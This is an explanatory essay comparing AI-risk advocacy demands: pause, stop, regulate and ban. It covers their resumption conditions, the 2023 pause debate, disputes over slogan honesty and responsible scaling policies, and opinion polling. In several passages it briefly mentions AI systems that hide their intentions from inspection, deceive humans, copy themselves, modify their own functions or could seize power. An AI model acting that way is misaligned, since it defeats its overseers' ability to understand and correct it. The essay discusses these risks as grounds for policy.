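# Pause, stop, slow, regulate or ban: which public demand works best for AI risk advocates?

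## What each demand asks for and when it would be lifted

AI risk advocates think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and want governments and companies to act before it does. Since late 2022 they have disagreed about what to ask for. They worry about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) and about the systems the leading companies hope to build next. These are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would outperform all humans at most of them. PauseAI, a volunteer campaign that began in 2023, asks governments for a pause. StopAI, a civil-resistance group, asks for a permanent ban. The non-profit ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, want states to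 prohibit superintelligence by international agreement. Others ask for slower progress or binding regulation.

The public hears the demand, which is the short request on a banner or at the top of an open letter. Few people read the documents that set out the detailed policy, and much of the disagreement is about how well the demand matches that policy. "Pause" implies that development will start again, "ban" implies that it will not, and "regulate" could mean almost anything. Advocates who win will also have to give a legislature a resumption condition, which states what must be true before a halted activity may start again. Some campaigns have written one down, others have left it vague, and StopAI rejects the idea of having one.

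### The demands in their own texts

The mildest demand is to slow down. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, made the case for it in a December 2022 essay, when many people who worried about AI risk thought slowing the technology was hopeless. The means she had in mind ranged from researchers choosing other projects to companies coordinating and governments passing laws. Most of these would not halt development outright, so the question of when to resume it doesn't arise.

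Regulation covers an even wider range of measures, so someone who signs up to "regulate AI" could get either binding requirements or voluntary guidelines. A bill that U.S. Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025 would bar companies from deploying an advanced AI system unless they take part in a federal evaluation programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The Stop Rogue AI Act of September 2026, as Common Dreams reported, would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely.

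A conditional pause is a halt that begins only when a model reaches a set level of danger in tests. Responsible scaling policies are similar but voluntary commitments, in which companies tie their own further development to safety measures. In 2025, the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* proposed a treaty under which countries would pause AI once their AI safety institutes find the risks unacceptable. In an earlier TIME essay, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, the group explained that it was reluctant to call for an immediate global pause because many people find one politically unpalatable when the missing pieces of AGI may be a long way off.

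The word "pause" became widely used through an open letter that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published in March 2023. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for "at least 6 months". The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), a bill, reprints the passage in its findings, along with the letter's fallback of a government moratorium if the labs could not quickly agree on a pause. The letter set a minimum of six months and no maximum, though most readers probably took it to mean roughly half a year.

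PauseAI (2024) kept the GPT-4 threshold but dropped the time limit. Its halt on training would last "until we know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control". The group urges individual countries to begin now but does not expect any of them to sustain a pause alone. In PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, the routes to a global halt are a treaty and a stoppage in the chip supply chain, where Nvidia, TSMC and ASML each have a near-monopoly.

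In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) issued a demand with a different target. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a legal prohibition on building superintelligence, but not other AI systems. FLI's release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, gives two conditions for lifting it. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it controllable, and there must be "strong public buy-in".

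ControlAI's founder makes a similar demand. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a group of countries that would use export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation to deter others from developing it. Miotti names no condition for lifting the prohibition and says only that no technical solution is in sight. *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's longer plan from 2024, has more of a timetable. It proposes first keeping anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, then setting up stable international institutions, and only after that developing transformative AI under human control.

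MIRI wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and it states this demand bluntly on principle. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, drew on MIRI's research to describe a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict some research. MIRI's researchers have since drafted the full text of such an agreement, meant to delay superintelligence until people can develop it safely.

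In its *Stop AI Proposal*, StopAI asks governments to permanently ban general-purpose AI at or above the level of GPT-4, destroy the models that already exist and disband the companies or divisions that make them. It reasons that no experiment could show that an AGI will stay safe forever, so no evidence could justify lifting the ban. It also wants every member of the enforcing agency to believe that controlling such a system is impossible. It would first cap training at 10^25 computing operations per model, about the figure it gives for GPT-4, but it would prefer a cap of 10^12, a ten-trillionth of that. An ordinary laptop can perform 10^12 operations in seconds, so the lower cap would outlaw nearly every useful neural network. StopAI says it would leave room for some specialised tools. It justifies the lower cap by comparison with the speed of IBM's Watson computer, and seems to have confused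 a total number of operations with a number of operations per second.

The last text is a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI, according to a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause would cover systems trained on 10^25 operations or more, and would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department.

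| Demand | What stops | Who acts | Resumption condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down (Grace, 2022) | Nothing outright | Researchers, companies, governments | None needed |
| Regulate (2025 Senate bill) | Deployment by developers outside federal evaluation | US government | The developer takes part and complies |
| Conditional pause | Development past a danger threshold | Regulators or AI safety institutes | Evidence that the risk will not arise |
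| FLI letter (March 2023) | Training beyond GPT-4 | AI labs, or governments if the labs fail to act | At least six months pass |
| PauseAI | Training beyond GPT-4 | Governments, ideally by treaty | People can build it safely and control it democratically |
| FLI statement (October 2025) | Superintelligence | Not specified | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| ControlAI | Superintelligence | The US, then a group of countries | None in Miotti's essay; a 20-year first phase in *A Narrow Path* |
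| MIRI | Large training runs and some research | States, through an international body | People can develop superintelligence safely |
| Sanders–Casar bill (September 2026) | Superintelligence; also training at or above 10^25 operations | US government | Never for superintelligence; for the rest, a working department with rules |
| StopAI | General-purpose AI from GPT-4 upward, existing models included | Governments | Never |

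### The words do not fix the content

Four of these demands set nearly the same limit, and the slogan "stop training models bigger than GPT-4" would fit all of them. FLI's letter and PauseAI's proposal both use GPT-4 as their reference point, while StopAI's proposal and the Sanders–Casar pause both set a cap of 10^25 operations, roughly GPT-4's scale. The demands differ in when they would end. FLI's pause would last six months, PauseAI's would last until an advance in knowledge, StopAI's prohibition would be permanent, and the Sanders–Casar pause would end when a government department opens.

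MIRI's researchers want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, which puts them closer to PauseAI than to StopAI, although people hear "shut it down" as a wish never to build it. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a 2026 funding appeal, PauseAI's public demand is a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, while its goal is that nobody builds superintelligent systems "until or unless" people know how to keep them safe. The "unless" allows for a permanent pause.

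Even a single statement can be labeled in different ways. FLI's statement of October 2025 calls for a "prohibition". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called it a "moratorium", and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described it as a ban until the technology "can be deployed safely". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, emphasized "for now" in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. All of these are defensible readings of a prohibition with two conditions for lifting it.

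Definitions of "superintelligence" also vary. FLI's context paragraph describes systems that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By most definitions, a system that matches people across a broad range of tasks is AGI. The permanent half of the bill therefore covers systems much less capable than those FLI's signatories asked to prohibit, and may cover systems only slightly more capable than those the leading companies already sell.

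### A hard case

Suppose a company has trained a model stronger than any before it, but short of superintelligence on any definition. It passes every test governments and companies have agreed on. Nobody can explain how it works inside, and most of the public objects to it. May the company release it and continue development?

If a model has passed its safety tests but nobody can explain how it works, a slowdown would still let the company go ahead, though perhaps later than it would like. The 2025 Senate bill would also allow it, provided the company has joined the federal programme and handed over what the law requires. Advocates of a conditional pause would let the model through too, because their threshold for a pause is based on test results and the model has passed. Safety institutes acting under the Existential Risk Observatory's treaty could in principle call an unexplained model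 an unacceptable risk, but they would be overruling their own results. Read literally, the 2023 FLI letter would hold the company back for only six months.

PauseAI would block the model. Passing tests doesn't show that anyone knows how to build such systems safely, and majority public opposition is at least a bad sign for democratic control, although an elected government might approve the model anyway. MIRI's treaty would also block it if the training run was large, because the treaty bans large runs regardless of what the finished model is like. StopAI would have the model destroyed.

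Under the Sanders–Casar proposal, the company may not proceed until the new department is ready, and then only if the department approves. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists traits that would bar a system even then, including the capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A model that passes every test has presumably shown none of these traits. The department has yet to write the rules that would determine whether anyone must be able to explain the model.

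FLI's 2025 statement and Miotti's proposal would both allow this model because it is not superintelligent, even though the prohibitions they call for sound harsher than a "pause". If the model were superintelligent, both would block it, and under FLI's statement the public's objection would be reason enough. In that case, the Sanders–Casar bill would forbid it permanently.

FLI's condition differs from MIRI's in giving the public a veto, whatever researchers conclude. If researchers worked out how the superintelligent model operates and agreed that it is safe, but the public still said no, MIRI's condition would be met and FLI's would not.

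### The 2023 debate over how a pause ends

The fullest argument about when to lift restrictions on AI took place in September 2023, during a debate week on whether to pause AI. It was held on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, an online discussion site for people trying to do the most good with limited resources.

Rohin Shah, who works at Google DeepMind on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), argued for a conditional pause over an unconditional one. In Shah's example, a developer would have to stop once its model could do 80% of the subtasks involved in copying and sustaining itself, with 80% reliability, and could resume only after showing that the associated risks would not arise. A conditional pause would start later, so safety researchers would have more powerful models to study. It may also last longer, because clearer evidence of danger would strengthen the will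 to stop. It should be easier to pass into law, because most people accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system and no company would have to give up something it is already doing. Shah conceded that an unconditional pause is harder to game and easier to explain, which is a big advantage when a public campaign can get across only about five words.

Holly Elmore, who went on to lead PauseAI's US organisation, gave three arguments against trying to stop just short of the danger. Nobody knows where the danger begins. A halt at the very edge is precarious, since the first company to break it might build superintelligence. Winning a pause also takes an unknown amount of time, so advocates cannot time it precisely. The third argument is a strong objection to waiting before asking for anything. It is a weaker objection to Shah's proposal, because a conditional law passed early would already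 be in force when a model reached the threshold. The first argument is harder to answer. Shah proposed setting the trigger low to allow for error, but the lower it is, the closer a conditional pause comes to the halt that Elmore wanted.

Matthew Barnett questioned when a moratorium on AI would be lifted. Some moratoriums end quickly, as the 1974 one on recombinant DNA research did, but others become long-lasting. Germany suspended nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. Barnett expected an AI moratorium to become long-lasting too if lifting it required proof of safety. The main worry is that an AI might hide its intentions even under close inspection, and without a breakthrough in understanding how these systems work internally, no developer could prove safety in six months, and perhaps not in decades. Barnett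 put the chance of open-ended restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years at between 10% and 50%. Barnett thought governments would probably need a worldwide police state to maintain such restrictions, because cheaper chips and better methods would enable more and more people to build the forbidden systems.

On enforcement, Shah replied that governments could also ban hardware improvements and AI research, and that this looked much easier than policing the whole planet. Elmore in effect accepts that a pause "until safe" could last a very long time. On that view, companies bear the burden of proof, and the halt should continue if they never show that their systems are safe. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how bad a very long pause would be.

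Barnett also warned that groups with other concerns, such as job losses, might take over a pause and prolong it. Under the data centre moratorium that Sanders introduced in March 2026, for example, construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products, preventing job displacement, protecting electricity bills and securing union jobs at the new sites. One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. The September bill's pause, by contrast, could end before anyone has learned to make AI safe, because it lasts only until a department has staff and rules. An administration that disliked the pause could shorten it by hiring quickly and writing lenient rules, while a Congress that liked it could extend it by withholding the money for staff.

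Critics of MIRI's treaty complain that it has no exit plan, because it lasts until people can develop superintelligence safely but includes no test for when that is. MIRI's supporters can fairly answer that working out the test is part of what the time is for, since anyone who could write it today would have solved most of the problem. That answer is less convincing on who decides when the treaty ends, which negotiators could settle now without knowing any of the science. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, has also suggested a way out, which is to enhance human intelligence first and leave the problem to smarter people. An opponent of pausing argued in the 2023 debate that alignment research made little progress while there were no capable models to experiment on, and a treaty that restricts research could slow the work that would let it end.

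The remaining objection is hardware overhang, the computing power and better methods that accumulate during a halt and could cause a sudden jump in AI capability when it ends. For example, if governments capped every training run at 1 unit of computing while usable computing power, counting chips and methods together, tripled each year, a developer could use 81 units after four years. If the cap were then lifted all at once, the next model could use 81 times as much computing power as the last legal one, and people would have had no chance to study models of intermediate size. The real figure depends heavily on what the halt covers. Chips alone, at the historical rate of doubling in performance for their price every two and a half years, would give a factor of 16 after ten years, and limits on chip production would shrink it further.

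Elmore said that an overhang could conceivably make a pause too dangerous. The reply to this objection was to raise the cap on a schedule. In the same illustration, a cap that doubles every year reaches 16 units after four years, which leaves a final step of about fivefold. Tripling the cap every year removes the final step, but it also removes the pause.

However, better methods let a developer get a more capable model out of the same amount of computing, so a cap meant to keep capability constant must fall over time. Shah assumed that an unconditional pause would need a falling cap for this reason, and StopAI says the same of its own limit. A campaign that wants no dangerous models during the halt and no sudden jump in capability after it is asking for a cap that falls and then slowly rises again, which is hard to convey in one word.

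## Whether a slogan should say what its advocates believe

Some advocates ask for regulation although they would rather see AI development stop. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (October 2023), Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signed as Gabe accused such people of lying. The two had discussed moratoriums with AI safety researchers, investors and politicians. They wrote that too many of these people thought a stop would be great but infeasible, and so argued only for what seemed feasible. According to the essay, these people feared losing influence if they stepped outside the Overton window, the range of policies that the public and politicians consider acceptable to discuss.

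The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Many people in AI safety believe that in a saner world all progress towards AGI would stop now.
2. In public they ask for something milder, which hides that belief.
3. Politicians and the public conclude that the experts see an acceptable way to continue.
4. Hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive.
5. So these people should say "stop".

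Leahy and Gabe also thought the silence was bad strategy, because each expert who stays quiet makes those who speak up look like a fringe.

MIRI adopted a similar practice for somewhat different reasons. Its *2024 Communications Strategy* (MIRI, 2024) explains why it says "shut it down" and ignores advice to be more diplomatic. Many other organisations already do the pragmatic coalition-building, and many of their staff agree with MIRI in private, so what was missing was a group that would speak candidly in public. It also argues that audiences are numb to ordinary political talk and know when someone is manipulating them. Probably most important, the measures MIRI wants are so drastic that it thinks only the full message will move anyone to take them. The first reason implies a division of labour, in which other groups could go on bargaining while MIRI is blunt, whereas Leahy and Gabe wanted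 everyone who held the belief to state it.

### Who holds the belief, and who hides it

The evidence that many experts privately want a stop is testimony from people campaigning for one. Neither Leahy and Gabe nor MIRI gave numbers. A commenter under the essay asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, or on the companies' safety teams held that view, and worried that critics would start treating honest disagreement as secret dishonesty. Leahy and Gabe also reported that some people, when pressed, turned out to want to keep racing. The public statement they proposed combines the claim that progress should stop with the claim that otherwise there is a more than 10% chance that everyone dies. Someone could accept that risk estimate and still prefer a conditional pause to a stop.

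At least two prominent people did hold something close to the belief, and said so publicly that month. Leahy and Gabe had called Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop responsible scaling policies, "the loudest silence". On 24 October, Christiano (2023) wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that a lasting, enforced global pause that also covered hardware would reduce risk more than even very good company policies, though he thought governments were unlikely to adopt one without much clearer evidence of danger. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the same policies, wrote that the world would pause now if it were up to him.

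Christiano also thought that companies could defensibly continue if they had a good enough plan for detecting and reacting to danger. Someone can consistently believe that an ideal world would pause and that a company in this world may continue, but the essay's phrase "in a saner world" doesn't clearly distinguish the two beliefs.

### Lying, omission and second best

Leahy and Gabe's charge depends on a broad definition of lying. In the most popular comment under their essay, a reader objected that most people would call hiding a belief misleading, or at most a lie by omission. An advocate who tells a senator that regulation will be enough, while believing that it won't, is lying in the ordinary sense. One who explains a licensing bill but never mentions wanting a stop is withholding a belief. An advocate who says "I'd prefer a stop, but this bill would help" hasn't misled anyone. The commenter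 compared this last case to someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it might pass, which is dishonest only if they hide that they want $20.

Omitting a belief is the difficult case, especially when somebody asks about it directly. Another commenter gave the example of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who testified to a U.S. Senate committee in May 2023. A senator quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then moved on to jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. When the question of his worst fears came up again, he spoke of causing "significant harm to the world" and did not mention extinction.

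Any short slogan has to leave things out, so omission alone doesn't make it dishonest. Its honesty depends on whether the audience can easily learn the rest. Christiano's and Karnofsky's disclosures help only partly, since few legislators read the forums where they appeared. The premises therefore support a duty to disclose the belief where policymakers will hear it, which is weaker than a duty to campaign on it. Leahy and Gabe ask for no more than this in one passage, saying that anyone who believes in a stop "can just write this publicly".

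### The quarrel over responsible scaling policies

The immediate cause of the essay was the responsible scaling policy, or RSP. An RSP states what level of capability a company's current protections can handle, and when continuing would be too dangerous until those protections improve. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) had set out the idea in September of that year. METR, then part of ARC, is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

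Evan Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its responsible scaling policy (RSP), argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that people who wanted a pause should support RSPs. Hubinger reasoned that anyone who asks for a pause presumably has a condition for resuming in mind, and could campaign to have it written into RSPs. Someone with no such condition wants a stop, which Hubinger thought unrealistic for the time being. Under Hubinger's proposal, companies would first adopt RSPs voluntarily, and governments would then make them law. The policies would leave the safety test blank for models that might be able to seize power, because nobody knew how to write that test. Companies that reached that point would have to halt until researchers could understand a model's inner workings well enough to rule out deception, even if that never happened.

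Leahy and Gabe thought the same policies were being used against them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used the RSP to present a moratorium as the extreme end of an extreme position, and ARC had called its proposal a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Gabe said people had since repeatedly told them they were a minority even within AI safety.

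The next day Simeon Campos (2023) made a more technical case in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He argued that the name "responsible scaling" implies, before any test, that scaling will continue. Anthropic's policy called some dangers "unlikely" without specifying whether that meant one in ten or one in a thousand. When Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers about the next class of models in Anthropic's scheme, several put the annual chance of extinction from such a model above 1%, and some as high as 5%. Campos also objected to the "white knight clause" in METR's proposal, which would let a company exceed its own limits if less careful rivals were pressing ahead. He thought the clause made the commitments worthless, because every company thinks of itself as careful.

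Supporters of RSPs had been fairly open about these limits. METR wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and Christiano said they couldn't replace regulation. Christiano also doubted the name, since even a tenfold cut in risk could leave a risk of extinction too high to call responsible. The name and the "middle ground" label probably misled more people than any false statement. Campos proposed calling the policies "voluntary safety commitments" and opening each one with a warning that it was not a model for legislation. The opening would also link to the policies that would be enough. A company or campaigner could follow this advice and still ask for the second-best policy.

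Hubinger replied that he also thought the existing RSPs were insufficient, and that the real disagreement was about whether adopting them would make it easier or harder to pass stricter laws later. Campos thought there was too little time to improve the rules gradually.

### What became of the promises to pause

Anthropic's first RSP "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in March 2025 the company dropped a promise, which Christiano had praised in 2023, to define the tests for each danger level before building models at the level below. Two months later, Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards because it could no longer show that its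 models posed a low risk of helping to make biological weapons. Those safeguards met the policy's condition, so the company did not have to pause.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0. It said that test results had been too ambiguous to persuade outsiders of the danger, that governments had moved slowly, and that it might be impossible for any company to meet the highest safety levels alone. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic will not commit to following those recommendations on its own.

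Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving models that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer has a significant lead. If all the competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are as good. The first kind of delay could therefore end because a rival has caught up, even if the model is no safer than before. Anthropic also says it can still pause at any other time.

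Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of RSPs, and accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had promised one. He did not expect any leading company to pause for long on its own because of such a policy. The old rule had also made honest testing harder, because declaring a model too dangerous could have forced a very costly halt. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities.

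One reader who replied to Karnofsky recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the RSP was binding on the company. Another called the change a broken promise on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky answered that METR's proposal had included an escape clause from the start, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause.

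OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its equivalent of an RSP, had a version of the white knight clause by April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework also required safeguards during development, as well as at release, for any model that reached the "Critical" level of danger. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. Within a day, Axios' *OpenAI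 blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

The critics of 2023 were largely right about Anthropic, which gave up its unilateral commitment before AI reached the highest danger levels. OpenAI's two-week pause shows that a company can stop some work when it nears a threshold, though the pause fell far short of what Hubinger had described. Someone who had disagreed with the critics in 2023 told one of them that the critic's view of RSPs had held up better. Karnofsky drew a different lesson: there was less political will to slow AI than he had hoped, and he thought this counted even more heavily against movements that wanted an immediate pause.

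### The same test for "pause", "ban" and near-certain extinction

"Pause" can mislead by leaving out how long the speaker expects it to last, just as "regulate" can mislead by leaving out a wish to stop. Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that it might be right to spend decades paused, or moving in small steps with further pauses between them. Many people who hear "pause" will think of months. A campaigner who expects a longer pause, and who knows about this misunderstanding but never corrects it, is lying by Leahy and Gabe's definition, though by the ordinary definition this is only an omission. Adding "until it's safe" removes most of the problem if the campaigner would accept a restart once that condition was met. "Pause" is a false description of what a campaigner wants if they would oppose a restart whatever the evidence.

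"Ban" and "shut it down" can mislead in the opposite direction from "pause", by suggesting that development should end permanently. MIRI wants superintelligence built eventually, but it put this in a footnote to its communications strategy, and a document about candour should state it more prominently. Leaving this out of the slogan does less harm than the omission in "pause", because the law MIRI wants would shut development down, probably for a long time. It could still mislead supporters who want the technology gone for good, and put off people who would accept a temporary ban.

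In a post defending StopAI's barricades, an organiser argued for a 99% chance of extinction. Most of the group's allies give lower figures, or none. Leahy and Gabe wrote "more than 10%", and Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers build it soon. The computer scientist Wei Dai gave about a 50% chance of disaster through failed alignment and, if alignment succeeds, a 50% chance of disaster anyway, which makes 75% in total. But Dai counts losing most of the future's potential value as a disaster, as well as extinction. MIRI is closer to StopAI, and says that misaligned superhuman systems will kill everyone. Some of the gap between StopAI's figure and the others may come from the time span, because StopAI asks whether an AGI could stay safe forever.

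StopAI isn't lying if its members believe the 99% figure, but it would mislead people if it presented that figure as the movement's shared view. It also doesn't need the number, since one reader of the organiser's post restated the case for disruptive protest without it, starting from the claims that companies are not on track to make AI safe and that market incentives push them the wrong way. Dai thought his own lower odds were more than enough to justify something like a pause.

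Dai was more worried about MIRI, which rests much of its public case on alignment being very hard. He expected that if researchers made progress on alignment in the next few years, or only appeared to and most people couldn't tell the difference, MIRI and its allies would lose too much credibility to switch to other arguments. He thought the damage might also spread to everyone who had called for a pause. He wanted campaigners to mention other dangers too, such as AI systems that are very good at persuading people, or humans who can't be trusted with so much power.

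A MIRI staff member replied that the organisation should say what it believes and accept the consequences if it turns out to be wrong. Talking about people misusing AI could also backfire by encouraging governments to race to build AI first. The staff member accepted that lawmakers would struggle to verify that a solution is generations away. They can much more easily check that the problem is unsolved and that experts disagree about how to solve it. Advocates can honestly say this whether they put the risk at 10% or 99%.

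## Which wording wins public and political support

In 2023 two advocates made opposite predictions about which demand would win support. Holly Elmore argued that a public message must be short, clear and memorable, and that "pause" is all three. Elmore thought "align AI" would not work because alignment is complicated and easy to misunderstand, and that "regulate AI" was too vague because it could mean regulating any part of AI, in conflicting ways. Elmore also thought "pause" was hard to misread in a harmful way and put the burden of proof on companies.

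Stephen Clare thought asking for a pause was bad politics, and pointed out that people who oppose new housing rarely ask for a halt to housebuilding. The group Clare considered most effective in Britain calls itself the Campaign to Protect Rural England, and in the 1940s it helped shape a planning system that grants permission to build only in the "public interest". AI campaigners could likewise ask for independent audits, ethics reviews, public risk reports and compensation for people whose jobs AI disrupts. A company that could not prove a new model safe would have no right to release it, or possibly even to train it. Clare expected this approach to be better received than a pause, and to come closer to the safe progress that most worried people want.

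Readers replied that this was a pause under another name. Clare had written that nobody knows how to mitigate the threats from advanced AI. If so, no company can supply the required proof, and a law demanding it would halt development for as long as PauseAI's condition would. The housing comparison is also awkward because opponents of housebuilding win partly by not saying what they want. A campaigner who demands audits expecting every company to fail is open to the same accusation of lying that Leahy and Gabe made against other advocates, though Clare did say openly that the requirements might be hard to meet. Another reader doubted that campaigners needed the softer message, since successful campaigns against earlier technologies had named the technology they opposed.

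### Support for one policy at a time

The first polls slightly supported Clare's view. In the week after FLI's letter of March 2023, YouGov found that 58% to 61% of U.S. adults favoured a pause on AI research, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used wording it considered more neutral and estimated 51%. It estimated support for regulating AI roughly as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines at 70%. However, Monmouth University had asked a very similar question about an FDA-style agency that January and found 55% support. The gap of 9 to 19 points between pausing and regulating is therefore weak evidence about how the words "pause" and "regulate" affect support, since two pollsters differed by 15 points on regulation alone.

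Verasight's 2025 poll, *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, found that 67% favoured pausing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". That condition, which is close to the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, made it hard to support the pause without also endorsing regulation. The question opened with "Some experts have proposed" and gave no argument against the idea.

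The Future of Life Institute's survey that autumn let people support as many of several approaches as they liked. According to *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% wanted an "immediate pause" until someone proves the technology safe. These add up to 137%, so at least 37% must have supported both.

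The pollster's own report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), gives further reason for caution. Regulating AI like software, presumably a much lighter approach, also ranked above a pause. The pause came second among people who knew least about what AI can already do, but 39% of them also supported unrestricted development, one of the highest shares of any group. Some of them were probably agreeing with whatever the pollster proposed.

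In another survey question, people had to pick one answer. On superhuman AI, 30% said nobody should ever develop it, and roughly 34% said nobody should until it is safe and controllable. For AI as capable as skilled human experts, the shares were 17% and 40%. StopAI wants a permanent ban on systems much weaker than either, so support for its demand is probably below 17%.

Pollsters with no stake in the dispute have mostly asked about the speed of AI development. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63% seven months earlier. In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters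 preferred careful development to rapid advancement, even though the second option mentioned staying ahead of countries like China. These results are encouraging for advocates of slowing AI down, but people who think AI is moving too fast could want anything from voluntary guidelines to StopAI's permanent ban.

| Poll | Fieldwork | U.S. adults | What the question was about | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
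| Rethink Priorities | 2023 | 2,444 | A pause on AI research | 51% |
| Rethink Priorities | 2023 | 2,444 | Regulation like the FDA's | 70% |
| Verasight | 30 July–4 August 2025 | 1,509 | "A temporary pause" until there are stronger regulations | 67% |
| Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 | "Slow, heavily regulated" development | 73% |
| Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 | An "immediate pause" until proof of safety | 64% |
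| Labow (AP-NORC) | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 | Whether AI is developing too quickly | 64% |

### Support when people have to choose

On 10 and 11 June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a polling and advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between mandatory safety standards, a ban and no regulation, two at a time. Voters preferred the standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban by 66% to 21%. They preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17% (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

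Whether a ban wins therefore depends on the alternative, and both results could occur without any voter changing their mind. The rankings below are invented, but they reproduce all three margins if we leave out people who weren't sure.

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Standards | Ban | No regulation |
| 24% | Ban | Standards | No regulation |
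| 12% | Standards | No regulation | Ban |
| 9% | No regulation | Standards | Ban |

With these voters, standards beat no regulation by 91 to 9 and a ban by 76 to 24, and a ban beats no regulation by 79 to 21. If a pollster asks about the ban alone, and people say yes to anything they prefer to no regulation, the ban gets 79% approval, although only 24% rank it first. The outcome depends on the 55% who rank standards first and a ban second. They would back a ban if the only alternative were no regulation, but would switch to standards if somebody proposed them. Opponents of a ban could therefore defeat it by proposing standards, and its supporters do best when no bill for standards is competing with it.

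Answers to the survey's questions about data centres followed the same pattern. An identically worded ban on new data centres in voters' own communities had 57% support when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% when the alternative included safety standards.

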